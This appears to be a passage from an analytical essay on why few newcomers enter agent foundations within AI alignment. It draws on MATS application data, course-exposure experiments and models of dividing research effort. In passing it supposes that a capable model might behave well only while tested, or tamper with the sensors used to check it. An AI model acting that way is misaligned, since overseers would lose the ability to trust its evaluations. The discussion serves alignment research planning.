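MATS asks people about their interests before they start, so its applications come closest to recording newcomers' preferences. It published the interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds. Interpretability attracted the most interest from both groups. In the summer round, both groups put understanding existing models ahead of controlling them, and put theory such as agent foundations and cooperative AI last. Women were more likely than men to be interested in cooperative AI and less likely to be interested in interpretability.

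Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 could choose any number of five tracks. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 687 of the 2,203 applicants (31%) chose theory and 1,683 (76%) chose empirical research, so at least 167 chose both. Thirty-six of the 126 offers went to people who had chosen theory, though some of those may have come from empirical mentors.

The 687 people who ticked the box for MATS's theory track cannot all want to work on agent foundations, since the track is broader than that and ticking a box takes no effort. But if even one in 50 were serious about agent foundations, that would be about 14 people, more than McAleese counted in all the subfield's organisations in 2025. Like AFFINE's surplus of applicants, this suggests that a lack of interest is not what keeps the subfield small.

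Agent foundations also competes with interpretability for the same people. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematical skill was the best predictor of whether interpretability mentors would rank an applicant. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had roughly three times the odds of being ranked, after controlling for research, engineering and other skills. The estimate is imprecise because the analysis covers only 325 applicants, not all of whom were ranked. A mathematician choosing between the two subfields would find eight interpretability streams in that analysis and few theory streams.

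The 2024 applicants rated research directions and the 2026 applicants ticked broad tracks, so the 31% can't show whether interest in theory has risen or fallen. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* compares five rounds, during which completed applications rose from 1,184 to 2,210, but it tracks only applicant numbers, education and student status. MATS presumably still has the earlier answers about research interests and could publish them by round.

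Applicants' choices also depend on which mentors are available. MATS's staff have described a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors, and one newcomer who wanted to think about the nature of intelligence wrote that they struggled to find a mentor with room for that and felt unsure about applying at all. None of the figures above include people who look at the list of mentors and decide not to apply.

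| Record | People covered | Response rate | Information on subfields |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 cohort | 342 admitted | Not published for the survey | None |
| AI Safety Fundamentals participants' next steps | 61 | Not published | None |
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 72 | 46% | None |
| AE Studio's survey of researchers, 2024 | About 125 | Unknown, open invitation | Theory rated least promising |
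| MATS applicants, 2024 | 1,331, plus 54 potential mentors | Part of the application | Theory lowest of three groups |
| MATS alumni, 2025 | 123 | Not published | Employer type only |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 2,203 | Part of the application | 31% chose theory |

### The study that would settle it

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which would compare people who only just got into a programme with people who only just missed. It works if the two groups are nearly alike, which seems plausible here because MATS (2026) found that application materials explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated people. A critic from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that the best two or three participants produce most of a programme's value and are never near the cutoff. This objection applies especially to agent foundations, which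 needs few people.

This design would measure the effect of a whole course. To measure the effect of one week, BlueDot would need to know what participants wanted to work on before and after the course, in cohorts that did and did not get that week. Let *B* be the share who name agent foundations when they apply and *A* the share who name it at the end, with a subscript 1 for cohorts that had the week and 0 for those that did not. The estimated effect is

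*(A₁ − B₁) − (A₀ − B₀)*.

In an invented example where interest rose from 2% to 5% in 2022 and fell from 2% to 1% in March 2024, the estimate would be 3 − (−1) = 4 percentage points. The question should be open-ended, because a list of answers that included agent foundations would itself introduce people to the subject.

The starting shares would be as useful as the change. If *B* fell steeply between 2022 and 2024, people were losing interest before they took the course, perhaps because language models had drawn them elsewhere. If *B* held steady and only *A* fell, the course would be the likelier cause. But leaving agent foundations out of the course could also have lowered *B*. Several participants told Jones that they had studied the curriculum online before applying, and someone who looked for agent foundations in the 2024 outline and did not find it may never have applied.

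BlueDot could avoid this by advertising one outline to everyone and then choosing at random which discussion groups get a week on agent foundations. Detecting a difference between 2% and 5% four times out of five would take about 585 people in each arm. Because members of a group influence one another, groups of eight with a modest correlation of 0.05 between members would raise that number by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, to about 790. BlueDot says it trained 3,500 people in 2024 across its courses, so it could probably reach that number by pooling several rounds. Asking people to rate their interest from 0 to 10 would need fewer participants, though ratings are a weaker guide to what they will do.

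A simpler version could use existing records. BlueDot has the 2022 cohort's career plans and knows which 123 people were working on AI safety two years later, so somebody could sort them by subfield from their public profiles, probably within a few days. The early 2023 cohort would add a comparison between groups that chose the agent foundations week and groups that kept governance, although the groups that chose theory were presumably already keener on it. Past applicants supplied their details for an admissions decision, so BlueDot would need their consent or a documented legal basis to use the data this way. For future cohorts, it could ask about subfield on the application form and again in the last session.

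## Experiments on how exposure to a subject changes what students choose

Nobody has randomly assigned alignment newcomers to a week on agent foundations, so the best evidence on what such a week might do comes from universities. At two of them, scheduling rules determined more or less by chance which subject students took shortly before they chose a degree. Economists have used the records to estimate how many students chose a different degree as a result.

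### A first-year paper at St. Gallen

First-year students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland attend the same lectures in business, economics and law, and each writes a substantial paper in one of the three. Students can rank the fields, and about 46% put business first, but the university gives each field a third of the students in every discussion section. A computer program works down a list of the section's members and moves people to their second or third choice once business is full.

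In *Exposure to Academic Fields and College Major Choice*, Fricke, Grogger and Steinmayr report that they were first told the order of this list was random. When they read the program's source code, they found that it was the reverse of the order in which students had bid for their section months earlier. Students did not know this, so they could hardly have exploited it. Students who ended up in different fields were also alike in almost everything the researchers could check, including age, nationality and whether they had taken an entrance exam.

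The main comparison covers 3,229 students who ranked business first, economics second and law third. The program gave 533 of them an economics paper. Writing it raised the share who chose economics as their major by 2.7 percentage points, in a sample where 5.9% chose it. That is about 14 extra students, and the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about five points. By graduation the estimate had fallen to 1.6 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the original 2.7. All of these students attended economics lectures anyway, so the experiment measured the effect of extra exposure rather than first exposure.

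Fricke and colleagues also compared all the university's students by the field of their paper, ignoring which field they had wanted to write about. In that comparison, writing an economics paper seems to raise the share of economics majors by 13.5 points, five times the better estimate. Most of the difference comes from students who already liked economics and got their first choice. Any comparison of BlueDot's early 2023 discussion groups would have the same problem, because each group chose its own topic.

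The topics of students' papers mattered too, and students also got their teaching assistants' topics more or less by chance. Fricke and colleagues called a topic typical if its title contained phrases that the public associates with economics, such as monetary policy or financial investments. Students with other topics, such as environmental regulation, became 3.6 points more likely to major in economics than those who wrote on business, while students with typical topics became about 3.7 points less likely. The researchers think the unusual topics showed students that the field was broader than they had assumed.

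This result is encouraging for agent foundations, a subfield that would surprise a newcomer who thinks alignment means training chatbots. A mathematician might learn from a single reading that the field uses logic. But the result is much less certain than the overall effect, because only about 80 students had typical topics and the researchers had to define "typical" themselves.

### Course order at West Point

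The evidence from the United States Military Academy at West Point is stronger. Second-year cadets there must take American politics, geography, economics and philosophy. The registrar assigns most of them politics and geography in one semester and economics and philosophy in the other, with the order left to chance. Cadets must declare a major during a four-to-five-week window early in the first of these semesters, so half of them start each subject just before they choose and the other half just after.

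Patterson, Pope and Feudo (2023), in *Timing Matters*, followed 8,777 cadets. Among those who took a course in the later semester, 2.6% initially chose the matching major. Taking it in the earlier semester raised that share by 2.9 percentage points. At graduation, 3.5% of the later group had the matching major, and the share in the earlier group was 1.4 points higher. About half the effect lasted, even though cadets needed only two signatures to switch majors and normally took no specialised courses before their third year.

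The table gives both experiments' results by subject. The base is the share of students who chose the subject, calculated for the whole sample at St. Gallen and, at West Point, for the cadets who took the course later.

| Experiment and subject | Base | Effect on first choice of major | At graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Gallen, economics | 5.9% | +2.7 points | +1.6, could be zero |
| St. Gallen, law | 0.7% | +1.6 points, less robust | +1.3, could be zero |
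| West Point, economics | 4.6% | +4.9 points | More than half remained |
| West Point, geography | 2.9% | +5.0 points | More than half remained |
| West Point, American politics | 1.2% | +1.6 points | More than half remained |
| West Point, philosophy | 1.6% | +0.6 points | None remained |

Philosophy, the closest of these subjects to agent foundations, gained the least, and it was the only one whose gain had disappeared by graduation. One subject at one academy is weak evidence, though, and cadets who face five years in the Army may have particular reasons to avoid philosophy.

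Even cadets who gave a course one of their lowest ratings and got one of their lowest grades in it were 0.9 points more likely to choose the subject if they took it before the deadline. Patterson and colleagues had expected good courses to attract cadets and bad ones to put them off. They prefer to explain the result by availability bias, in which people mistake how easily an option comes to mind for how good it is. They attribute the lasting part of the effect to status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

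Because the registrar assigned courses in pairs, it is impossible to tell which subjects the extra majors would otherwise have chosen. Cadets drawn to politics and geography may all have come from economics and philosophy. The order of courses did not change how many chose science or engineering. If alignment courses work the same way, a week on agent foundations would probably draw people mostly from neighbouring subfields and bring few new people into alignment.

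The time of day a class meets also has an effect. The Maryland Population Research Center's *Pope on how majors get chosen* reports that cadets were about 10% less likely to major in a subject if their class in it met at 7:30 a.m. BlueDot taught agent foundations near the end of its course, which was also a poor slot.

### Botany in British universities

In both experiments the subject stayed on the curriculum, whereas botany largely left it. Drea (2011), in *The End of the Botany Degree in the UK*, recorded that the University of Reading had dropped its botany degree three years earlier. By 2013 nobody could study for one in Britain. Whild (2013), in *Where Have All The Botanists Gone?*, pointed out that this was partly a change of name, because several universities still taught plant science. Only nine universities listed plant science degrees in 2008.

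The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, which supports plant science, commissioned a study to find out whether Britain was running short of plant scientists. Stagg, Wahlberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Uptake of Plant Sciences in the UK*, examined enrolment figures and interviewed plant scientists at a sample of universities. They found that plant science degrees were closing because very few students wanted them, so in this case the lack of interest came before the closures. Interest was low long before university, and earlier research suggested that pupils had largely formed their attitudes to school subjects by age 14.

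The foundation had reason to worry about a shortage, but its researchers, Stagg and colleagues, could not detect any fall in postgraduate work in plant science over the previous ten years, despite the closures. Universities had moved much of the teaching into general biology degrees, and some researchers were arriving through biochemistry or cell biology. Most interviewees had no trouble recruiting doctoral students when they had money to pay them. The figures fluctuated and the sample was small, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.

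Low student demand can do lasting damage to a subject. Some universities with few plant science students were less likely to appoint plant scientists when posts came up, and a department without plant scientists cannot teach much about plants. This feedback is central to *The botanical education extinction and the fall of plant awareness*, in which Stroud, Fennell and colleagues (2022) argue that cuts to the curriculum produce fewer botanists, who then teach fewer students, in a "self-accelerating cycle". By their count, British universities produced 565 plant science graduates and about 105,000 general biology graduates between 2007 and 2019, or one for every 185.

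This ratio shows that plant scientists are scarce, but not that cuts made them scarce, since Stroud and colleagues give no comparable earlier figure and have no comparison group. They counted eleven universities offering plant degrees, two more than the 2008 list, though the two counts may use different definitions. The Biologist's *Regrowing plant science* puts the number at fewer than ten and reports further closures. The cycle is plausible, but it seems to have started with a lack of interest among teenagers.

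After the botany degrees closed, biology students could still take a module on plants and discover that they liked it. Agent foundations did not keep a similar place in BlueDot's course, which dropped its optional week without moving "Embedded Agents" into another unit.

### Pathology in American medical schools

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue, blood and other samples. American medical students used to take a separate pathology course, but from the early 2000s many schools reorganised their teaching around body systems, so that students learn the anatomy and pathology of the heart together, for example. Recruitment into pathology then fell. According to Jagwire, Augusta University's news site, final-year students from US medical schools filled 64% of the pathology training posts offered through the main national match in 2008 and 40% about nine years later. The number of posts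 grew by 18% over the same period, so the number of these students fell less sharply, by about a quarter.

In pathology, the decline came after the change to the curriculum, and many pathologists concluded that the change had caused it. A committee of the College of American Pathologists tested this. *Experiential exposure as the key to recruiting medical students into pathology* (Holloman, Berg and colleagues, 2023) summarises the committee's three surveys, one of which compared the schools that produce the most future pathologists with those that produce the fewest. Cindy McCloskey, who chaired the committee, told Newitt (2022) that it found no difference between students who had taken a separate course and those who had not, and she advised colleagues to stop blaming the curriculum.

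McCloskey and her colleagues concluded that students rarely saw pathologists at work. Medical students spend their third and fourth years rotating through hospital departments, and pathology is almost never a required stop. In the survey of fourth-year students, these rotations ranked second of seventeen influences on choice of specialty, and the classroom curriculum ranked thirteenth. The committee's finding went against what many in its own profession believed, which makes it more credible. But people are often poor judges of what influenced them, and schools differ in many ways besides their curricula.

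The reorganisation may still have changed how students think of the subject. The Pathologist's *Undermined and Undervalued* cites a survey in which 96% of students under the old curriculum considered pathology central to medicine, compared with 49% under the new one. Either opinion of a field can fall a long way without measurably changing who enters it, or the committee's surveys missed the effect. The dispute was still open in February 2026, when CAP Today (2026), the College's magazine, listed the new curricula as one suspected cause, along with stereotypes about autopsies and a false rumour that there were no jobs.

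Pathology also provides the closest example of a subject being restored without recruitment recovering. Some schools and hospitals have tried to renew students' contact with the field through days in the laboratory and fellowships after the second year. *Osteopathic versus allopathic medical school pathology curricula*, a survey of students at Michigan State University, describes these efforts as having limited success in increasing the number of students who apply for pathology training and are accepted. The efforts reached only some students and did not bring back the old course, so they are weak evidence about what a full restoration would do. But they suggest that restoring a topic for a few volunteers is unlikely to reverse a decline in recruitment.

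### From undergraduates to alignment newcomers

The students in the two experiments were about 20 years old and had to take the courses their university assigned. People who apply for an alignment course are generally older, have chosen the subject themselves and can read whatever they like online. These are reasons to expect a syllabus to matter less for them, but the West Point results cast some doubt on two of them.

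Cadets who had said before they arrived that they were interested in a subject responded to the timing of the course at least as strongly as the others, and possibly more strongly, though the estimate is imprecise. So an existing interest doesn't seem to protect people from being influenced by what they happen to be studying. Delaying the economics course halved the number of cadets who initially chose the subject, even though they could read about it whenever they wanted and knew they would take the course a few months later. Similarly, a sequence on the Alignment Forum may do little for a participant who has never heard of it and is choosing a project that week.

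Easy access to a subject probably matters more after the first course. At West Point, cadets who were introduced to a subject late partly caught up, because more of them switched into it before graduating. An alignment newcomer who comes across embedded agency a year after the course could also switch, but it is harder in alignment. A cadet needed two signatures, while someone moving from interpretability to agent foundations has to learn a good deal of logic and find a new mentor. Alignment careers have also been short so far, and many researchers are still in their first subfield. If people tend to stay where they start, the effect of a first course could last longer than it did among the cadets.

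The amount of exposure suggests the opposite. St. Gallen students worked on their papers for about four months, and cadets had several weeks of classes before they had to choose, while agent foundations had only about half an hour of reading in 2022. But it came in the last week before participants started their projects, which is the best place on the course if availability bias drives people's choices, at least for those who were still attending.

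Neither experiment tested the effect of removing a subject. Every student at St. Gallen heard lectures on economics, and every cadet eventually took all four courses. BlueDot's participants after 2023 were taught no agent foundations, and few had a university department nearby that taught it. Dropping a subject from the field's most widely used course could therefore have a larger effect than moving it by a semester. The argument is weaker for decision theory, which philosophy departments teach, and for cooperative AI, which has its own course.

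In BlueDot's January 2022 cohort, 123 people went on to work on AI safety. If 1.3% of them, the share of the field working on agent foundations in 2025, would have entered that subfield without any reading on it, that is 1.6 people. The lasting effect at West Point was a 39% increase, or 1.4 percentage points. As a rough estimate, a 39% increase would add 0.6 of a person, while an increase of 1.4 percentage points would add 1.7 people. The larger figure is probably too high, given how little time the course spent on the subject.

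No survey of alumni could reliably detect a gain of one person. But at a 10% exit rate, agent foundations needs less than one newcomer a year to stay the same size, so one extra recruit from each large cohort could decide whether the field shrinks, provided somebody will pay that person. A university can usually teach a few more economics students at little cost, which is why students at St. Gallen and West Point who changed their minds could so easily change their degrees.

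## What a narrower intake means for research diversity

One extra theorist per cohort may matter even in a field of about 600 people, because a newcomer who joins eight people in agent foundations could easily contribute more than a newcomer who joins 122 in interpretability. But the newcomer to agent foundations would contribute nothing if that approach cannot work. Philosophers of science have studied this trade-off with simple mathematical models. They had chemists and doctors in mind, but alignment researchers also choose between rival approaches, none of which is sure to succeed.

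### Why it can pay to back the worse approach

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-rays, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist who uses X-rays has the better chance, so they all use X-rays. They have not solved the problem, because only model-building could have solved it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had built models.

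The reason is that each additional person usually adds less to an approach than the one before. Kitcher gave each approach a ceiling, *c*, which is its chance of success with unlimited staff. With *n* researchers the chance is

*c*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The chance rises fast at first and then levels off just below *c*.

Suppose 100 alignment researchers can choose between a popular approach with a ceiling of 0.5 and a neglected one with a ceiling of 0.2. Let *k* be 1/20 for both, and assume their chances of success are independent. These numbers are invented. If all 100 take the popular approach, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − e⁻⁵), or 49.7%. If 20 of them move to the neglected approach, the popular one still has a 49.1% chance and the neglected one has 12.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.491)(1 − 0.126), or 55.5%.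 Those 20 people had added only 0.6 points to the popular approach's chance of success. The best possible split, 64 and 36, gives 56.6%, so moving 20 people brings most of the benefit.

If the ceiling of the neglected approach drops to 0.02, moving 20 people gains less than 0.1 points, and even the best split, 89 and 11, gains less than 0.2.

The case for diversity therefore depends on whether the neglected approach has roughly a 20% or a 2% chance of success, which nobody can measure in advance. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that a project rests on either sound or faulty assumptions, so its true chance is one or zero and any figure in between is a bet. A supporter and a sceptic of agent foundations could accept everything else in the model and still disagree about where to send newcomers, because they would assign the approach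 different chances.

Two other assumptions matter almost as much. One is how much the two approaches' successes overlap. Supporters of agent foundations expect it to be most useful if AI changes so much that today's methods fail. If it succeeds only when those methods fail, moving 20 people raises the total to 61.7%. (Kitcher also assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, to keep the algebra simple.) But researchers might be able to apply a theory of agents only if they already had tools good enough to find the agent inside a neural network. In that case the theory would succeed only where interpretability had also succeeded, and moving 20 people would slightly lower the total.

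The other assumption is about time. Suppose researchers have only a fifth as long, and five people working for one year achieve as much as one person working for five. Then *n*/20 becomes *n*/100, the popular approach is far from its ceiling, and each person working on it still adds noticeably to the chance of success. Moving 20 people to the neglected approach now lowers that chance from 31.6% to 30.2%. Moving even one person is worthwhile only if the neglected approach has a ceiling above 27%, compared with 0.7% on the longer timeline. This is the strongest argument from short timelines, and it doesn't require anyone to think that theory is worthless.

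| Assumptions | All 100 on the popular approach | 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 0.2, independent successes | 49.7% | 55.5% |
| Ceiling 0.02, independent successes | 49.7% | 49.7% (0.06 points higher) |
| Ceiling 0.2, works only where the popular approach fails | 49.7% | 61.7% |
| Ceiling 0.2, works only where the popular approach also works | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Ceiling 0.2, independent successes, a fifth of the time | 31.6% | 30.2% |

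### Prizes, priority and partial knowledge

Kitcher thought that ambition might spread researchers out even with nobody in charge. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. Crowding an approach then lowers each person's chance. With ceilings of 0.5 and 0.2, people would keep switching until 79 worked on the popular approach and 21 on the neglected one. If the neglected approach had a ceiling of 0.02, nobody would switch to it, because a lone theorist would have a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.5% for staying put. The group would still do best with 11 theorists.

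Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used the same kind of reasoning to defend giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery of the same thing brings society little extra benefit, so it makes sense not to reward it. According to Strevens, this custom also draws more people to the most promising approach than a milder scheme would, while leaving some on the others.

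This argument works only if the winner has discovered something real. Romero (2017) points out in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that scientists earn credit when a journal publishes their work, before anyone has repeated it. When researchers repeated a set of published psychology experiments, about 39% held up. Scientists at the drug company Amgen could confirm only 11% of 53 landmark cancer papers. The priority rule spreads people over new projects but gives them little reason to check old ones, even if much published work is wrong.

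Muldoon and Weisberg's main objection to both Kitcher's and Strevens's models is that they assume scientists know how many people work on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project, and varied how many colleagues each could see. With full information, the scientists spread out well. As they saw fewer colleagues, more of them took the easier project, and eventually all of them did. They could not see how crowded it was, so they overestimated what they would add. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule makes this worse.

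Newcomers to alignment resemble these short-sighted scientists. A course participant sees about eight classmates and a reading list, and is unlikely to know that interpretability has fifteen times as many people as agent foundations. A sentence giving those numbers might do more for research diversity than another reading, at least for participants who want to work where they are most needed. In a small field, though, people could make the opposite mistake. When Muldoon and Weisberg simulated only 50 scientists with differing beliefs about how hard the projects were, about 17% wrongly chose the harder one.

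### When a field gives up too early

Newcomers also learn from other people's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in papers from 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better and learns from their own and their colleagues' results. If the new drug is better but an unlucky run of results persuades every doctor to drop it, nobody tests it again or discovers the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, doctors with fewer contacts took longer to agree but settled on the better drug more often.

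His historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, saw no bacteria, and concluded that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows the species that causes ulcers poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who eventually proved the connection, won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

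MIRI's loss of hope in agent foundations could have had the same effect as Palmer's study, putting off people who would otherwise have tried the problems for themselves. MIRI knew the subject better than anyone, and outsiders had little other evidence to go on. When more than 100 local groups teach from one organisation's curriculum, newcomers are even more likely to see the same evidence and reach the same conclusion.

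But Zollman's result is fragile. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a more effective new drug, larger samples and bigger groups. Having fewer contacts helped only when there were few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the rival treatments. Otherwise it slowed everyone down. Zollman (2025) now describes the relationship between networks and belief as quite complex.

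Agent foundations has few researchers and produces few results, so it meets two of those conditions. Nobody knows whether it meets the third, because nobody knows how its prospects compare with those of rival approaches. Its theories are also harder to test than the bacterial explanation of ulcers. Any doctor with the right stain could have looked for the bacteria, but it is hard to say what result would show that a theory of agency had failed.

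In Zollman's model, diversity is useful only for a while. Doctors with very firm beliefs also benefited from keeping both options open, but if they had few contacts as well, they never agreed. A subfield that never gave up, whatever the evidence, would make the opposite mistake from the ulcer researchers.

### Easy problems and hard ones

In these models, researchers choose by weighing chances of success. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the real process is much cruder. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

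Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges between them. He produces small but tangible results that funders can see, so he stays. After enough rounds of this, most of the field works on problems that yield quick results, whether or not anyone judged those problems to be the most important.

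Wentworth admits that this process would work the same way if the easy problems were also the right ones, so it can explain the crowding without showing that the crowding is a mistake.

He adds that many newcomers flinch from hard problems. For example, a newcomer working on Alice's problem realises that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She sees no way to begin, so she turns back to something easier and then finds a reason why the easier work will help. He thinks employers make this worse, because the head of a company racing to build powerful AI will prefer whichever safety theory is most compatible with racing.

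Wentworth mostly blames recruitment, not syllabi. Effective altruism student clubs bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, but he thinks the hard problems need people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, working in a community largely separate from the current field. That separation would resemble Zollman's sparse networks. If he is right, restoring "Embedded Agents" to an introductory course would achieve little, since most participants would flinch from the problem. Many newcomers do say they want to try theory, and 31% of MATS applicants chose that track, but the flinching Wentworth describes begins only after they have started work.

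Readers disagreed about the essay. One reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", meaning that researchers are right to choose problems they can make progress on, and thought that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of MATS participants. Another found the account of flinching insightful but thought that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. The point about tractability seems right, because some progress on a less important problem is worth more than no progress on a more important one. But if researchers always chose problems this way, they would never find out whether a hard problem had become easier.

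### Problems that decision-makers can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, makes the stronger claim that some popular safety work may do harm. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. Dai assumes they are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for illegible problems, which are too obscure for the people in charge to worry about. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

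If Dai is right, the worked example understates the case for diversity, because the last 20 people to join the popular approach might be lowering the chance of a good outcome. Agent foundations and decision theory are illegible to nearly everyone who decides whether to release a model.

The weakest part of Dai's argument is its assumption that leaders would wait to release AI systems until obvious flaws were fixed. One commenter noted that about a week after Grok, xAI's chatbot, began calling itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders release systems with obvious flaws, fixing those flaws makes the systems safer without bringing the release forward. The same commenter worried that Dai's advice could divert scarce people from urgent problems to fruitless speculation, and asked for examples of obscure problems that had later turned out to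 matter.

Dai also reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that people sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can solve an obscure one. Learning to align current models, for example, might build the skills needed to align later ones. This is a good reason to start with legible problems, but not for everyone to stay on them.

The commenter who gave the Pentagon example also asked which philosophical problems could not wait until people had built an AI system that accepts correction. Perhaps most of them could wait, if such a system is possible. But at least some of the theory would have to come first, because nobody has a settled account of what it would mean for a much more capable system to accept correction. Agent foundations tries to define this, among other things.

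Part of the dispute was about agent foundations. One reader said the field's heyday made people so afraid of speeding up AI that they avoided trying concrete ideas. Another replied that studying agents matters more than ever, now that a language model can produce many different agents.

### The case for concentration

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written before agents became common, argues for an experimental approach to alignment. It notes that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trying things, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and predicts that progress on alignment will come the same way. It criticizes Christiano for turning to mathematical arguments about neural networks.

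Experiments also let researchers correct mistakes faster. A researcher can learn within days that a defence fails against a known attack and try another, while a theorist can spend years on a definition before anyone finds a case it gets wrong. With little time left, that difference could favour experiments even if theory were considerably more promising.

However, the record of deep learning is weaker evidence for alignment than it looks. Engineers trying to make a model more capable can usually tell whether they have succeeded by checking whether it solves more problems. It is harder to tell whether a model is aligned, because a capable model might behave well only while people are testing it. If nobody can trust the tests, trial and error loses much of its advantage.

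These arguments support putting most people on empirical work, but they give less guidance on how many should do something else. In the worked example with plenty of time, assigning one researcher in 100 to the neglected approach is right only if its ceiling is below 1%. About 1% of researchers in the real field work on agent foundations. The comparison is loose because the other 99% work on several approaches, but it suggests that anyone who puts theory's ceiling at even a few per cent should want more theorists, unless they think time is very short.

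### A fellowship that recruits for breadth

Some programmes have looked for people with unusual backgrounds. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a summer fellowship that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary theory and law with alignment mentors. It hopes to diversify the field's "portfolio of AI safety bets", an idea similar to Kitcher's.

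In 2023 the program accepted 18 fellows and 11 mentors for three months, including six weeks together in Prague. Nora and Dusan report in *Retrospective* that the typical fellow was near the end of a doctorate or just past it, with about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows. They were closer to the people Wentworth wants than to the undergraduates he complains about.

Several chose subjects that the introductory courses had neglected. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that met a list of requirements from updateless decision theory, which is related to functional decision theory. His algorithm met many of them but not some important ones, and the project helped show which requirements conflict. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, asked what groups of language models might do that a single model could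 not. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that learn a community's rules by watching who breaks them. Agent foundations, decision theory and cooperative AI each gained at least one researcher for the summer.

Nora and Dusan said they were excited by the results and surprised by how many fellows stayed committed to work on AI risk. They believed the programme had brought more people into the field than in 2022. But they had no comparison group, and they did not publish how many fellows were still doing theory a year later. They also let a few experienced fellows work without a mentor and thought this had gone well. Doing the same could help agent foundations, which is short of mentors, but only with people who already know how to do research.

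PIBBSS's 2024 round in London produced 12 projects, at least seven of them about language models or how neural networks learn. Six of eight mentors rated the results at least seven out of ten, and one described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". PIBBSS reported more work on current machine learning systems and more publishable results than in 2023. It planned to balance technical and theoretical work better in future rounds, so the organisers seem to have thought that the shift towards current systems had gone far enough.

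The shift happened in a programme that was trying to recruit for breadth, among people who had mostly trained in other subjects. BlueDot's reading list is unlikely to have caused it. More plausible causes are mentors' interests, a London office full of alignment researchers, and the availability of good language models to experiment on. Mateusz Bagiński, who did one of the few conceptual projects that year, on what drives minds to pursue goals, later created AFFINE, the main training seminar for agent foundations. If the fellowship of a dozen people helped lead him to do that, its value to the subfield could be much larger than a count of projects would suggest. PIBBSS didn't follow its fellows for long enough to tell whether it did.

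### AI systems in place of theorists

AI systems now prove major theorems, and computers can check those proofs line by line. Agent foundations is largely mathematics, so these systems might be able to do the work of the theorists the field failed to recruit. If so, it would matter much less whether newcomers read about embedded agency.

In the worked example, help of this kind would raise *k*. Two theorists working on the neglected approach without AI give it a 1.9% chance of success. If AI makes each of them five times as productive, the chance rises to 7.9%, the same as for ten theorists without AI. A subfield with nobody in it gains nothing, because AI is assumed only to multiply people's work. On this assumption, AI makes the first few theorists more valuable and reduces the need for a large intake. If AI systems could also choose the questions, the assumption would fail and the subfield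 might not need people at all.

The five-and-ten problem, from the start of the subject, shows the difference. A current model could probably find the proof that leads the program to take the $5 bill, since Löb's theorem is standard mathematics, and a computer would confirm that the proof is valid. The fault is in the program's definition of what would happen if it took the $10 bill. Somebody has to notice that the definition is wrong and propose a better one, and no proof checker can test whether the new definition captures what people mean by "would have happened".

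Dai calls the missing ability AI philosophical competence. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists it among neglected problems, as something that AI-assisted safety research will need. A model trained on mathematics gets a clear signal of success, but in philosophy it gets mostly the opinions of philosophers. It could therefore become far better at proofs than at judging definitions. Dai is somewhat hopeful that future AI advisers could explain obscure problems to the people in charge, but thinks this would depend on the same competence.

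Much of agent foundations is about when people can rely on a system more capable than they are. If such a system proposes a definition of trustworthiness, people can check its proofs by machine, but they cannot rely on its judgment that the definition is right. They would need someone who could find cases where a system meets the definition and still does harm.

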